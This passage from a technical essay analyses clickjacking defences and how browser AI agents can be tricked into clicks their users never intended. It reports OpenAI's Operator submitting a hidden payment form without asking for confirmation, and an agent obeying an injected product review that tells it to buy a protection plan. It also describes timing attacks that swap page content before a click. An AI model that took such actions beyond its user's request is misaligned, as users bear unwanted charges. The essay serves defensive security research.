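This defence works only if the attack needs a frame and the site knows who may frame it. The second condition fails for content meant to appear on other people's pages. As Huang and colleagues point out, Facebook would have to list much of the web to keep its "Like" button working. A payment company's card form has a similar problem, although the company can list the shops it serves.

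Browsers have also made framing less useful to attackers. They now withhold most login cookies from a page framed by another site (Yibelo, 2024). The shop's page loads as if the visitor were logged out, so a click on "Pay now" has no account to charge.

### Double-clickjacking

Paulos Yibelo, whom Hurley (2025) identifies as a security engineer at Amazon, published an attack in December 2024 that needs no frame. The attacker's site opens a second window that asks the visitor to double-click, perhaps to prove they are human. The first click closes that window, and the second lands on the page underneath, where the attacker has meanwhile loaded another site's request to give an app access to the visitor's account.

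That request is an ordinary page in its own window, so the header that forbids framing doesn't apply. The visitor is also logged in, as if they had opened the page themselves. Both clicks are real input, but the visitor meant them for the window that disappeared.

Yibelo demonstrated account takeovers at Salesforce, Slack and Shopify, and wrote that the technique bypassed all known clickjacking protections. Huang and colleagues had already tested a double-click attack in 2012 that also used a separate window, and its target was a Google page that forbade framing. They found defences that stopped nearly all of those attempts, but they simulated these defences in the experiment, and website owners could not simply switch them on.

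Yibelo suggested a script that sites could use without waiting for browsers to change. It keeps important buttons disabled until someone moves the mouse or presses Tab. Dropbox, Stripe and GitHub use similar scripts. Yibelo also proposed a new header that sites could use to have the browser limit rapid switching between windows during a double-click.

### Checking that the button was visible

A site that has to allow framing can check whether its button was visible when the click arrived. The browser function IntersectionObserver notifies a script when an element enters or leaves the visible part of a page. Its second version, introduced in Chrome in 2019, also reports whether other content may be covering the element and whether the page has applied effects such as transparency to it. A card form can then ignore clicks unless its button has been in plain view for, say, the past second.

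The browser is supposed to report a button as visible only when it is sure, so it may report a visible button as hidden. Chrome similarly ignores presses on its permission buttons while something covers them.

Huang and colleagues had built a more literal version of this check, called InContext, for Internet Explorer 9. A site marked a button as sensitive. When someone clicked it, the browser took a screenshot of that area and compared it with an image of the button rendered alone. If the two differed, the browser cancelled the click. The comparison took at most about 30 milliseconds. Because InContext used a screenshot, it could also detect another program's window in front of the button, which IntersectionObserver cannot do because it considers only the contents of the page.

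Neither method detects a fake pointer, because the button is visible. Against that attack, Huang and colleagues tried freezing the rest of the screen when the real pointer came within 20 pixels of the sensitive area. The fake pointer stopped moving, and the number of people fooled fell from 31 of 72 to 3 of 72, about the same rate as with no attack.

All these checks depend on people noticing what is on their screen. *Clickjacking Revisited* (2013) describes five attacks that exploit the limits of human perception and get past the defences of the time, in some cases with a 100% success rate. It concludes that such attacks are hard to prevent because human perception is so complex.

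### Waiting before accepting a click

The usual way to protect temporal integrity is to make a newly displayed dialog ignore clicks for a short time. Huang and colleagues tested delays of 250 and 500 milliseconds against the double-click attack. A 1984 study had found that the two clicks of a double-click were most often 250 milliseconds apart, and Windows by default allowed up to 500. The attack fooled 2 of 91 people with the shorter delay and 1 of 89 with the longer one.

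The researchers preferred a rule that requires the pointer to leave the sensitive area and come back before a click counts. None of the 88 people tested with this rule fell for the attack. The rule doesn't make users wait for a timer, and an attacker can't defeat it by persuading someone to hold still for a few seconds.

The fast game was harder to stop, because an attacker who knows about a delay can put the button in place slightly early. The researchers added a half-second delay after the pointer entered the button, on top of their other defences. Only 3 of 73 people then pressed "Like" the first time the pointer reached it, compared with 78 of 84 without any defence. But 45 of the 73 eventually pressed it. Many had seen the button, moved the mouse around it for several seconds and then decided to click, so a longer delay would not have stopped them.

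### When an agent does the clicking

A browser agent has different strengths and weaknesses from the people in that study. The fake pointer should have little effect on it, because an agent finds a button's position from a screenshot or names the element, and doesn't rely on watching the pointer. A game that rewards fast clicking would also do little to rush an agent that takes several seconds over every click.

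| Defence | What it assumes about the clicker | Effect when an agent clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Header that forbids framing | Nothing | The same |
| Withholding login cookies from frames | Nothing | The same |
| Visibility check | They act on what is visible on the screen | Blocks clicks on hidden buttons, but not clicks prompted by hidden text |
| Delay of up to a second | They notice a change within that time | Little, if the agent doesn't look again |
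| Waiting for the pointer to move | They moved it on purpose | Little, since software moves it automatically |

An agent that reads the page as text can receive words that no person could see. This occasionally helps, because if the text includes the contents of the transparent frame, the agent may find a "Pay now" button where a person sees only "Play video". But an attacker can also hide an instruction in the page that leads the agent to press a fully visible button. The visibility check then correctly passes, because it tests whether anything covers the button and doesn't examine the text that prompted the click.

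Briefly ignoring clicks on a new dialog fails to protect an agent because an agent acts on much older information than a person does. Suppose an agent takes a screenshot and clicks 6.5 seconds later, about the average in one study. A dialog appears one second after the screenshot and ignores clicks for half a second. By the time the agent clicks, the dialog has been accepting input for five seconds, and the agent has not seen it. Covering the slowest click in that study would require a delay of more than 13 seconds, which few people would tolerate. Even then, the delay would help only if the agent took a new screenshot before clicking.

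Defences that wait for mouse movement are no better. Chrome's agent sends a mouse movement before it presses a button, so the pointer can enter a sensitive area without anyone reconsidering the click. Yibelo's script might accidentally stop Chrome's agent, because the agent sends no events to a disabled button and so might never enable it.

### The hidden payment form and Operator

In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tried ordinary clickjacking on Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked in its own browser. They built a blog's landing page with one visible button, "Enter the blog", and lined up the button with a hidden form from another site that would trigger a simulated payment. They then asked Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post.

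Operator clicked the button and submitted the hidden form in the logged-in session. It did not ask the user to confirm, although it was designed to do so before sensitive actions. The model had to recognise an action as sensitive before it would ask, and clicking a button to enter a blog did not appear sensitive.

The case study describes a single constructed scenario and gives no success rate. It also has no human comparison, and a person asked to enter the blog would probably have pressed the same button. It therefore shows that an old attack works on an agent, but not that agents are easier to fool than people. Jones and colleagues report similar weaknesses in other agents but keep the details confidential. They told OpenAI about the problems before publishing, and OpenAI has since added mitigations.

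Jones and colleagues blame the failure partly on the agent's reliance on an old screenshot. But as they describe the page, the hidden form was in place from the start, so a new screenshot would have looked the same. Comparing the visible button with the element that would receive the click could have exposed the mismatch. If the payment site had forbidden framing, the attack would have failed whatever the agent did.

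### When the page changes before the click

In other attacks, the page is harmless when the agent looks at it and changes before the agent clicks. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because a program checks something and then acts as if it were still true. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for browser agents with a function Bind(a, s), the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. If s₁ is the page when the agent looks and s₂ is the page when it clicks, the agent is exposed when

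s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).

A click at the same point on the screen can hit "Continue Reading" in one page state, s₁, and "Subscribe Now" in another, s₂. To exploit this, an attacker only needs to control the web page and guess roughly when the agent will be busy. The same problem can occur without an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement can load a moment after the article and cover the place where the agent is about to click.

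Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. The pages changed in three ways:

- **Layout.** A popup or advertisement took the place of the agent's target in five cases.
- **Values.** Something the agent had relied on changed in seven cases. In one, the agent was to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had looked.
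- **Expiry.** A one-time code or a CAPTCHA ran out before the agent submitted it in two cases.

Seven of the agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, failed in every value and expiry case but in none of the layout cases. These three select an element in the page, whereas the seven click at coordinates. If something covers or moves the element, an agent that selected it still reaches it or gets an error, while an agent that sends coordinates clicks on whatever is now at that position.

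The expiry cases are the least worrying, because a slow person would fail them too and the agent doesn't click anything it didn't mean to. The value cases matter more, because the agent clicks the right button, with the right label, and still buys a ticket its user had told it not to buy.

The researchers then added a check to a sample agent published by OpenAI. A monitor records changes to the page's structure, text and element sizes from the moment the agent looks at the page. Just before the click, the software checks this record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the click and alerts the user. The researchers ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if the agent went wrong even once. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the check and in none with it. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no difference.

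The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It can't be perfect, because the page may still change between the check and the click, but that gap was about 0.13 seconds. This gives an attacker about 1/77 of the time that ten seconds of planning would, and the attacker can't tell when the gap will come.

The 0% failure rate means that the agent stopped, not that it finished the task. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also trigger the monitor. An agent that stopped for every advertisement would be safe but of little use, and their main evaluation covers vulnerability, protection and speed without giving a false-alarm rate.

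Browsers might do better by letting an agent attach a condition to a click. The agent would ask the browser to press a button only if it was still the same element in the same place, and the browser would check and press in one step. This would close the remaining gap between checking and pressing for the details the condition covered.

### How long an agent's screenshot stays in use

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between screenshot and click for a desktop agent using Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten tasks, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Ten tasks are too few for a precise average, but even the shortest delay was several times a person's reaction time.

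Xu then tested what an attacker could do in that time if they could already run a program on the user's computer. This assumes much more access than control of a web page, and such an attacker could do plenty of harm without the agent. Each attack began one second after the screenshot. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent's click went to the attacker, with 45 trials for each figure.

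| What changed after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covered the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A small hidden window appeared over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| A transparent layer switched on inside the web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Xu had positioned the small window for Claude. Qwen tended to click slightly lower on the screen and missed it, so its 0% doesn't show that it detected the window. An attacker who knew which model was in use could move the window.

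Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click and checks for changes, first in a 160 by 160 pixel square around the target, then in the rest of the screen, and finally in the list of open windows. With Claude as the agent, it stopped all 180 attacks that used visible windows and added less than 0.1 seconds to each click. It stopped only one of 45 attacks that used a transparent layer, and only because an unrelated animation happened to change the picture. A transparent layer changes no pixels, so even a recent screenshot can't reveal it. Xu proposes also checking the page's DOM but did not test this.

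There were no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but that may be due more to the desktop than to the defence. The agent stops if more than 0.2% of the screen outside the square changes, a limit Xu set by measuring a clean Ubuntu desktop with little moving on it. On a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, that is about 4,100 pixels. A common size of web advertisement, 300 by 250, has 75,000 pixels, so one animated advertisement on an ordinary news site could stop every click.

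### Chrome's check before its agent clicks

Chrome's built-in agent has a two-stage check of this kind. The browser keeps a copy of the page content the agent last observed, and Chromium's click tool does not run until the browser has validated the target.

The first applies when the agent clicks at coordinates. Chromium looks up which frame was at that point in the last observation and compares it with the frame there now. If an advertisement from another site has moved under the click, the browser normally cancels the action and returns an error indicating that the frame's location has changed. The comparison is fairly coarse because it counts frames as a match if they use the same part of the browser's display system.

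In the second stage, which runs closer to the page, Chromium finds the element that would receive the click and compares it with the one the agent observed. A comment in the code describes the aim as "no change between observation and time of use".

The record passed to the second stage contains the element's identifier and position but not its text. The check should therefore catch many of the layout changes that defeated agents clicking at coordinates. It would probably miss the change in ticket price from $500 to $700, because the "Buy" button is still the same element in the same place.

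Chromium's check would probably also have allowed the click in the Operator case, because it compares the page with its own earlier state, and a hidden form that was there all along has not changed. Protecting visual integrity requires a different defence, since this check protects only temporal integrity.

Chromium's developers note two gaps in code comments. If the agent has not observed the page yet, there is nothing to compare, and the developers still have to consider what to do in that case. The search for the element at a given point also mishandles some unusual shapes, and needs more work to avoid dropping actions unnecessarily. In August 2026, Chromium's agent code included a separate test file for changes involving popups.

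### Training against deceptive interfaces

The checks so far compare the page with an earlier state or look for something hidden, but many misleading pages neither change nor hide anything. A download site may have a large, bright "Download" button that is an advertisement, beside a small link to the actual file. Huang and colleagues deliberately left this kind of deception out of their defence, because a person who misreads a visible button still means to press it.

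Deceptive designs may fool agents more often than people. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cuvin, Zhu and Yang in which such designs misled agents 70% of the time and people 31%. The paper also introduces DUDE, a defence in which a second model, the evaluator, judges each click before it happens. The evaluator receives the screenshot, the task and the position of the click, then labels the click as legitimate, useless or deceptive, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Only clicks labelled legitimate go ahead.

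The researchers trained the evaluator with a reward of γ, its confidence, for a correct label and −α·ω·γ for a wrong one. The factor α reduces the penalty in ambiguous cases, and ω reflects how serious the mistake is. The value of ω is 1 for rejecting a legitimate click and 10 for approving a deceptive one. If α is 1 and the evaluator is 80% confident, the penalty is 0.8 for the first mistake and 8 for the second. When the researchers removed ω, the evaluator approved 27.53% of deceptive clicks, up from 9.75%.

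In a second stage, another model summarised the evaluator's remaining mistakes as written advice, which the evaluator then received with each new click. The examples came from a collection of 1,407 annotated screenshots, 497 of them deceptive. The researchers took 200 of the deceptive screenshots from real websites and generated the other 297.

They tested three agents on 200 tasks, first alone and then with a small or a larger evaluator. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, then the share in which the agent fell for a deceptive element.

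| Agent | Alone | Small evaluator | Larger evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.5% / 2.0% | 33.5% / 0% | 63.5% / 0.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 43.5% / 23.5% | 35.5% / 0% | 58.0% / 1.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 9.5% / 4.0% | 36.5% / 2.5% | 60.5% / 1.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report an overall reduction of 53.8% in susceptibility to deception, but the results for UI-TARS are the most useful. Without an evaluator, the other two agents were rarely deceived because they rarely made progress on their tasks. GLM failed about 86.5% of its tasks by clicking on places that did nothing. UI-TARS was more competent and was deceived in almost a quarter of its tasks. The larger evaluator nearly eliminated these deceptions and increased the number of tasks UI-TARS completed. The smaller evaluator stopped every deceptive click, but UI-TARS completed fewer tasks with it.

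These numbers warrant caution. The paper says agents had at most three steps per task, yet reports averages of up to 28.67 steps, so the test conditions are unclear. The gain was also much smaller when the researchers gave a closed-source model only the written advice, without retraining it, with deception falling from 25% of tasks to 19.38%.

The tests used fixed screenshots, so they don't cover pages that change before the click. The evaluator also relies only on the screenshot, in which a click on a transparent "Pay now" button looks the same as a click on the "Play video" button beneath it.

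## Whether an agent's click expresses its user's intention

An agent can press a fully visible button on an honest shop's page and still do something its user didn't want. Software that examines only the page can't rule this out. Iqbal's system, INTACT, checks what each element on a page can do and who put it there. But the user's intent "is not encoded in the page", so INTACT asks the user about choices it can't settle from the page.

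### Delegated intention

A person who clicks "Pay now" usually wants to pay and has chosen to do it by clicking. Someone who asks an agent to reorder printer ink wants the ink but may never think about a button. This is a delegated intention, in which the user wants an outcome and leaves the steps to the agent.

People delegate to each other in the same way. If you send a colleague out for ink, you don't decide which till they use, and you wouldn't complain that they used one without permission. You would complain if they also signed you up for monthly deliveries. By the same standard, an agent's click is part of what the user intended if it meets two conditions:

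1. It helps bring about the outcome the user asked for.
2. It doesn't commit the user to anything they wouldn't expect the task to involve.

The second condition is vague, and broad instructions make it harder to apply. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's Operator with requests such as summarising a page. Operator was more likely to take sensitive actions without asking if the user added that they were stepping away for coffee and that Operator should take care of things. A user who says this probably doesn't want interruptions, but they haven't agreed to whatever the page might suggest.

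### One order, four clicks

Suppose a user wants one black ink cartridge from a shop that already has their card. The order could go in four ways.

Suppose an agent fills a shopping basket, and the user looks it over and types "press Pay now". When the agent clicks the button, the user intended that click, because they chose the action and knew what it would do.

**The agent accepts terms the user never considered.** The user types "reorder my black ink" and leaves. At the checkout, the agent ticks a box to accept the shop's terms and presses "Pay now". If the terms only cover things like returns, the delegated intention covers the tick, because accepting such terms is an ordinary part of buying ink. If they include a monthly delivery, the user intended the order but not the subscription. People also accept terms without reading them, but they at least know that there were terms, while this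 user may not find out until a second cartridge arrives. Allowing the shop to send notifications would also fail the second condition.

**The agent misreads the page.** The shop sells single cartridges and boxes of twelve, and the agent buys a box by mistake. A person who made this mistake would have meant to press the button but misunderstood what it would buy. Here the user wanted one cartridge and never thought about the button.

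*Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of slides from November 2025, gives a similar example. WebMCP is a proposal from Google and Microsoft that lets a page offer agents named functions, called tools, to use instead of clicking. In the example, a shop names a tool "finalizeCart", which could mean either reviewing the basket or completing the purchase. The user only wants to see the basket, but the agent may buy what is in it. The slides raise the question of whether the agent or the shop should be responsible for the mistake, and note that this isn't really a security concern.

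**The agent follows a prompt injection.** An attacker posts a product review saying that buyers must add a protection plan to keep their printer's warranty. The agent adds the plan and pays. The user did not intend to buy the plan or make a payment that included it. Iqbal describes such an agent as a "confused deputy", a program that someone without the necessary authority has tricked into using its own.

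| What the agent does | What the user decided | Did the user intend the click? |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the named button | To press "Pay now" for a basket they had seen | Yes |
| Accepts unseen terms | To reorder ink | Yes for the ink, no for the subscription |
| Misreads the page | To buy one cartridge | No |
| Follows an injection | To buy one cartridge | No |

If the agent clicks through the browser, the "Pay now" button receives the same trusted event in all four cases. Because the event is equally likely under each explanation, it is not evidence for one over another. A shop that believed 2% of agents' payments resulted from mistakes or injections would have no reason to change that figure after another trusted click.

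The agent may not be able to tell these cases apart either. Shapira and colleagues wrote their injections as helpful advice about the task, such as a notice that the page was out of date, with a link to a newer one. If the agent believes the notice, it treats following the link as part of its task.

Shapira and colleagues suggest using a second model to judge whether a proposed action follows from the user's request. This model receives only the request and the action, so text on the page can't influence it directly, and it might well reject the protection plan. But because the model doesn't receive the basket's contents, it could approve pressing "Pay now" for the request "reorder my black ink" even when the basket holds a dozen cartridges.

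### The argument against relying on the click

These cases support an argument about the browser's checks:

1. The checks treat input as a sign that somebody wants something to happen on the page.
2. Input can be such a sign because a person normally has to decide to click or press a key at that moment.
3. A browser agent can supply input without a fresh decision by a person.
4. So if an agent may be clicking, passing the check no longer shows that a person made such a decision.

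The user who typed "press Pay now" did make a fresh decision, and the user who asked for ink wanted the shop to receive an order. The argument is only that the site can't learn either fact from the click.

### Clicking by habit

One objection is to the first premise. WHATWG says user activation is meant to prevent annoyance, and Byers sees very little meaning in the signal. People also click without much thought. Nottingham (2026), in *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story*, argues that people who had to negotiate with every site separately would give up out of exhaustion, and cites cookie banners as proof. If a tired person's click on "Accept all" is weak evidence of what they want, an agent's click cannot be much weaker evidence.

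This is mostly right about popups, since a browser can limit a page to one popup per click without knowing what anybody wanted. But even the limited purpose WHATWG gives depends on somebody watching. A user who is away from the screen can't connect a popup with the click that allowed it, or decide to avoid the site in future.

The objection is weaker where browsers rely more on the click, as Chrome does when it omits some download warnings after a user gesture. Habit also has limits, since someone who accepts cookies without reading would probably stop at a button labeled "Pay $400".

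The first premise is therefore too strong. A person's input was always a poor sign of what they wanted, and how poor depended on the feature. An agent's click is an even poorer sign, which matters most for downloads, files and payments.

### Speech software also clicks

Another objection is that speech software already clicks for people who can't use a mouse, as the HTML Standard expects, and nobody doubts that the click belongs to the person who spoke.

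Apple's Safari team treats agents the same way. In June 2026 it opposed WebMCP, and Mike Wyrzykowski wrote for the team that an agent acting for a user is "in effect, assistive technology". *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes this with approval, along with the team's view that an agent should operate a site as its user would.

The important difference between speech software and an AI agent is who chooses the action. When a user says "click Pay now", speech software finds and presses the button the user chose, but an agent told to "reorder my ink" chooses the buttons itself. The WebMCP draft from Web Machine Learning, a W3C community group, similarly lists assistive technologies separately from agents, which it defines as autonomous assistants that can understand a user's goals and act to achieve them.

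Speech software can also click a button that nobody chose, for example if it hears "pay" when the person said "play". But the person had just given a command about a particular button, so they are likely to notice the mistake. A user who delegated a whole order to an agent may not be watching, and so may miss a wrong click.

The same program can be on either side of this distinction. An agent told to press "Pay now" does the same job as speech software. Some people may also need an agent to use a site at all. *Incubation* (2026), the W3C TAG's review of WebMCP, records Marcos Cáceres's example of an agent that books flights for people who find on-screen calendars hard to use. If such a person asks for a flight on 3 May, they have chosen the date, even if the agent needs a dozen clicks to enter it.

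Some clicks made by software carry out a person's choice exactly, so a rule that discounts all of them is wrong. That doesn't make a click better evidence of the user's intention, because the page can't detect whether the user or the agent chose the button.

### The browser as the user's agent

A third objection is that the browser already acts for its user, as the W3C's term "user agent" suggests, so perhaps its software may click for them as well. W3C's *User Agents* (2026), a note that the TAG published in October, supports this. It counts generative AI systems that take automated actions for people as user agents, and describes such software as performing "actions requested or authorized by the user".

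A user who tells an agent to press "Pay now" has requested that click, and a user who asks for ink has authorised the purchase of one cartridge. Neither user has requested or authorised a subscription, a box of twelve or a protection plan. An agent with general permission to act for a user can still do things the user didn't want.

The actions that browsers traditionally take for people are also easier to undo. If a browser wrongly blocks a popup, the user can allow it and try again. Cancelling an order or subscription takes more work, and the user must first know about it.

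The note gives user agents duties of protection, honesty and loyalty. Honesty includes clearly telling users about automatic actions and their consequences, and letting them control whether and when they make a decision. An agent that accepted a monthly delivery without mentioning it would fail this duty, even if it was trying to serve its user. The note is not a binding standard, and W3C's members have not endorsed it. But it gives a sensible answer to the objection: software may act for its user on certain conditions, and a click doesn't show whether the software has met them.

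The shop also has an interest in whether the click expresses the user's intention, because if it sends twelve cartridges to someone who wanted one, it may have to take eleven back. Nottingham points out that a browser balances its user's interests against those of the sites the user visits, and in that sense is an agent for the sites too.

### Labelling an agent's clicks

Browsers could signal to sites which clicks came from agents. A similar proposal predates current AI agents. shekyan (2019), in *[Proposal] Synthetic user events dispatched from isolated worlds*, proposed that browsers set navigator.webdriver to true when an extension generated input, and later suggested doing the same for any input that didn't come from "human interface devices" such as mice and keyboards.

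This would have covered speech software as well. Like navigator.webdriver today, the test version did not identify particular clicks. As shekyan acknowledged, an extension could also avoid the test version by inserting its script into the page.

Shapira and colleagues propose an "Agent-Origin Protocol", under which agents would identify themselves to websites by sending an identifier and the type of agent. They compare it to the User-Agent header, in which a browser sends its name and version with each request. A site could then ask for extra verification before accepting an agent's submission, moderate it more strictly or count agents' visits separately. Agent developers, browser makers and websites would have to agree on a standard.

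A header would reach the shop's server but not the script that handles a click on "Pay now". For the script to detect an agent's click, the browser would have to mark the click event, perhaps with an attribute alongside isTrusted.

Either kind of label would be identical in all four ink orders, since an agent clicked each time. The shop could learn from it that an agent was involved, but not whether the user wanted the result. Shapira and colleagues list the protocol as relevant to only one of their nine types of attack. In that type, an agent acts without authorisation in an account the user is logged in to, for example by posting a comment.

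Chrome already has a narrow label of this kind. WebMCP lets a developer turn a web form into a tool that an agent can fill in. According to Chrome for Developers' *Declarative API*, the user must still click "Submit" unless the developer allows automatic submission. When an agent triggers the form, the submission event's agentInvoked attribute is true.

The developers of Angular, a framework for building web applications, noticed that the attribute reveals an agent's involvement only when the agent submits the form. If the agent fills in the form and a person clicks to submit it, the attribute doesn't reveal the agent's involvement, even though software may have chosen everything the form contains.

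The label is also rare so far. In August 2026, Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on WebMCP, reported about 20,000 registrations of form tools in Chrome's trial, compared with about 172 million registrations of tools written in JavaScript.

### What sites could do with a label

The best use of a label would be to require a person for important actions. A shop could let an agent fill the basket but require the user to make the payment. If the browser attaches the label and the model can't remove it, this could help even when injected text causes the agent to press "Pay now", because the shop would still know that an agent had pressed it.

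Sites could also misuse the power to call the user back. At a W3C (2025) session on agentic browsing, one participant said, apparently sarcastically, that they couldn't imagine how a website might abuse such a control. A shop, for instance, could call the user back for every special offer until the user approved its requests without reading them.

Other sites might refuse agents. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which each site would state its rules for agents. According to the paper, shops and booking services are likely to find this attractive, but some sites that depend on human attention, such as those funded by advertising, may not. A reliable label would make it easy for those sites to turn agents away, including agents used by people who can't operate the site themselves. The Safari team objects to this kind of separate treatment altogether.

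Labelling all software-generated input would also let every site detect that a visitor used speech control or something similar, which could reveal a disability. Labelling only AI agents would avoid some of this, but browsers would have to decide which programs counted as agents. It would be difficult to classify a speech program that carries out exact commands and also accepts requests such as "reorder my ink".

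Even if browsers labelled agents' clicks, desktop agents could still click through the operating system without a label. In August, Farolino told the TAG that WebMCP can't verify whether a human is controlling the browser, because a program could use a page's tools through the browser's debugging protocol. Developers who expect sites to block their agents have a reason to use an unlabelled route.

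*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* accepts that some agents will break the rules, and suggests that sites concentrate on detecting those while benefiting from the rest. A label would be good evidence that an agent had clicked, and the approach is reasonable as long as sites don't also treat a missing label as good evidence that a person had. A shop that dropped its other fraud checks for unlabelled orders could be worse off than before.

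A more informative label would record whether the user chose the particular action. Both a spoken "click Pay now" and a typed "press Pay now" would qualify, so the label would not identify people who use speech control. A browser could apply this label most reliably when it received the user's instruction directly, as it does with a built-in agent. With an outside agent, it would have to rely on the agent's report of what the user asked.

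## Confirmations and other replacements for the click

A browser with its own agent can ask the user whether they want something instead of inferring it from a click. Chrome and Claude in Chrome both ask people to approve plans or particular actions. If they asked about every click, the agent would save its user no work, so software has to decide which actions need a person's approval. Sometimes that software follows a fixed rule, and sometimes it is an AI model, which can misjudge an action.

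### Chrome's plan and its second model

Google calls Chrome's agent feature auto browse. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user types a request and Gemini replies with a plan. The user checks that Gemini has understood the request, the open page and any personal details, then presses "Start Task".

That press is better evidence of intention than a click on a web page, because the person has just had the chance to read what the agent will do. But the plan comes before the agent reaches the shop's checkout, so a plan to buy one black cartridge can't include a monthly delivery that appears only in the terms.

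Once the task starts, one Gemini model, the planner, reads the pages and proposes each action. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks every proposal:

1. The planner proposes an action, such as a click on "Add to cart".
2. The critic receives facts about that action but none of the page's unfiltered text.
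3. If the action serves the user's goal, Chrome carries it out.
4. If it doesn't, the critic rejects it and tells the planner why, so that the planner can try something else. After repeated rejections, the planner can return control to the user.

Text on a page can't influence the critic directly, because the critic never receives it. But like the second model that Shapira and colleagues proposed, the critic may approve a click on "Pay now" without receiving any information about what is in the basket. Parker doesn't list the facts the critic receives, so it is hard to judge how often this would happen.

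### Which sites the agent may use

Chrome also restricts the origins an agent can work with during a task. Parker describes two sets: read-only origins, whose pages the agent may read, and read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. For an ink order, the printer maker's site might be read-only and the shop's read-writable. If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome doesn't send the frame's contents to the model.

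A gating function, which doesn't receive web content either, decides which origins are relevant to the task. A variant of the critic checks each new origin before the agent opens it, even if the page started the navigation. A fixed rule also limits the addresses the model generates to known, public ones, because an invented address could carry the user's private data to an attacker's server.

The browser enforces these limits, but a model helps set them, so if the gating function wrongly admits an origin, Chrome will enforce the wrong limit. Chrome's first version was also simpler than the design, tracking only the read-writable set.

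Iqbal points out a further gap, which is that Chrome's agent treats whatever an advertiser's script writes into the shop's page as the shop's own. Limits on origins also can't stop an agent from making mistakes within an approved site, such as ordering the wrong ink from the right shop.

### When Chrome needs a person

| When Chrome involves the person | What triggers it | How it can miss a case |
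|---|---|---|
| Before a task starts | Every task | The plan can't cover what later pages contain |
| Before the agent opens certain sites, such as banks | A fixed list | The site isn't on the list |
| Before the agent signs in with a saved password | Use of Google's password manager | The user gave permission for that site earlier |
| Before a purchase, message or similar action | Mostly a model's judgement | The model doesn't recognise the action as sensitive |

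Text on a page cannot override the list of sensitive sites, just as it cannot override Chrome's block on file pickers during an agent's task. The list fails predictably, because a bank missing from it stays missing until Google adds it.

When Gemini signs in to a site, the password manager enters the password, and the model never receives it. But Chrome remembers the sites where a user has allowed Gemini to sign in, so this permission can be months old, like a camera permission the agent inherits. If the user is already logged in, the agent doesn't need to sign in.

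For purchases, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or have the user complete the step. Google is just as cautious on its help page, where it writes that Gemini "may" ask the user to take over for payments, terms of service and new accounts, and "aims" to ask before sending messages, changing data or submitting forms. Google lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini might make, and holds the user responsible for such purchases.

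This caution seems justified because Operator submitted a hidden payment form without asking. Chrome also uses a classifier to check each page for prompt injection while the planner works, but Parker acknowledges that it can't flag everything. Google also attacks its agent with automatically generated malicious sites. Parker doesn't say how often those attacks succeed, so outsiders can't tell how often the model-based checks fail.

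When Chrome does hand over the payment, the person takes control of the tab and sees the shop's checkout instead of just a yes-or-no question. They can then notice, for example, that the order is for a box of twelve or a monthly delivery. They might still press "Pay now" without looking, but they at least make the click themselves.

### Claude in Chrome's permission modes

Claude in Chrome lets the user choose how often it asks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes.

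| Mode | When Claude asks | What checks its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve, formerly "Ask before acting" | For a plan, then for sensitive actions and anything outside the plan | The user |
| Automatically approve | When it can't find a safe way to continue, or keeps running into blocks | A safety check on every action |
| Skip all approvals, formerly "Act without asking" | It doesn't pause to ask | Nothing automatic |

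In the guide's summary of manual approval, Claude pauses before each action, but in the fuller explanation, the user approves a plan that names the websites and the approach. Claude then works within that plan on its own and asks again before using a site outside it, downloading a file or entering sensitive information.

In automatic mode, the safety check looks for problems such as prompt injection or attempts to send private data elsewhere. It blocks actions it classifies as unsafe, and Claude then looks for a safer way to finish. Anthropic had outside experts try to get dangerous actions past the check but does not report the results. The company still recommends manual approval or close supervision for tasks that involve money, important files or messages in the user's name.

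The guide's description of the skip mode, in which Claude supposedly doesn't pause, contradicts its rule that Claude needs explicit permission in every mode before changing permission settings, granting authorisations or entering potentially sensitive information. Perhaps "all approvals" means all except these. Anthropic should clarify this, because someone choosing this mode needs to know whether Claude will stop before typing their address into an unfamiliar form.

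Downloads are less protected. Claude must ask before downloading a file, even on a site where the user has chosen "Always allow actions", but downloading isn't on the shorter list that applies in every mode. In skip mode, Claude can therefore apparently save a file without asking if it trusts the source.

Anthropic prohibits Claude from taking some actions even with the user's permission, including buying things, creating accounts, handling card details and following instructions found in emails or web pages. Claude could therefore put ink in the basket but would have to leave the payment to the user. The guide doesn't explain what enforces the prohibitions. If the model has to recognise a purchase before it refuses, a disguised payment button could defeat the rule, as one did with Operator. An employer's list of blocked sites is easier to enforce because it depends only on the site's address.

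The mode also determines how much harm a false request can do, as it did with the forged click in Claude for Chrome.

### What makes a confirmation better evidence than a click

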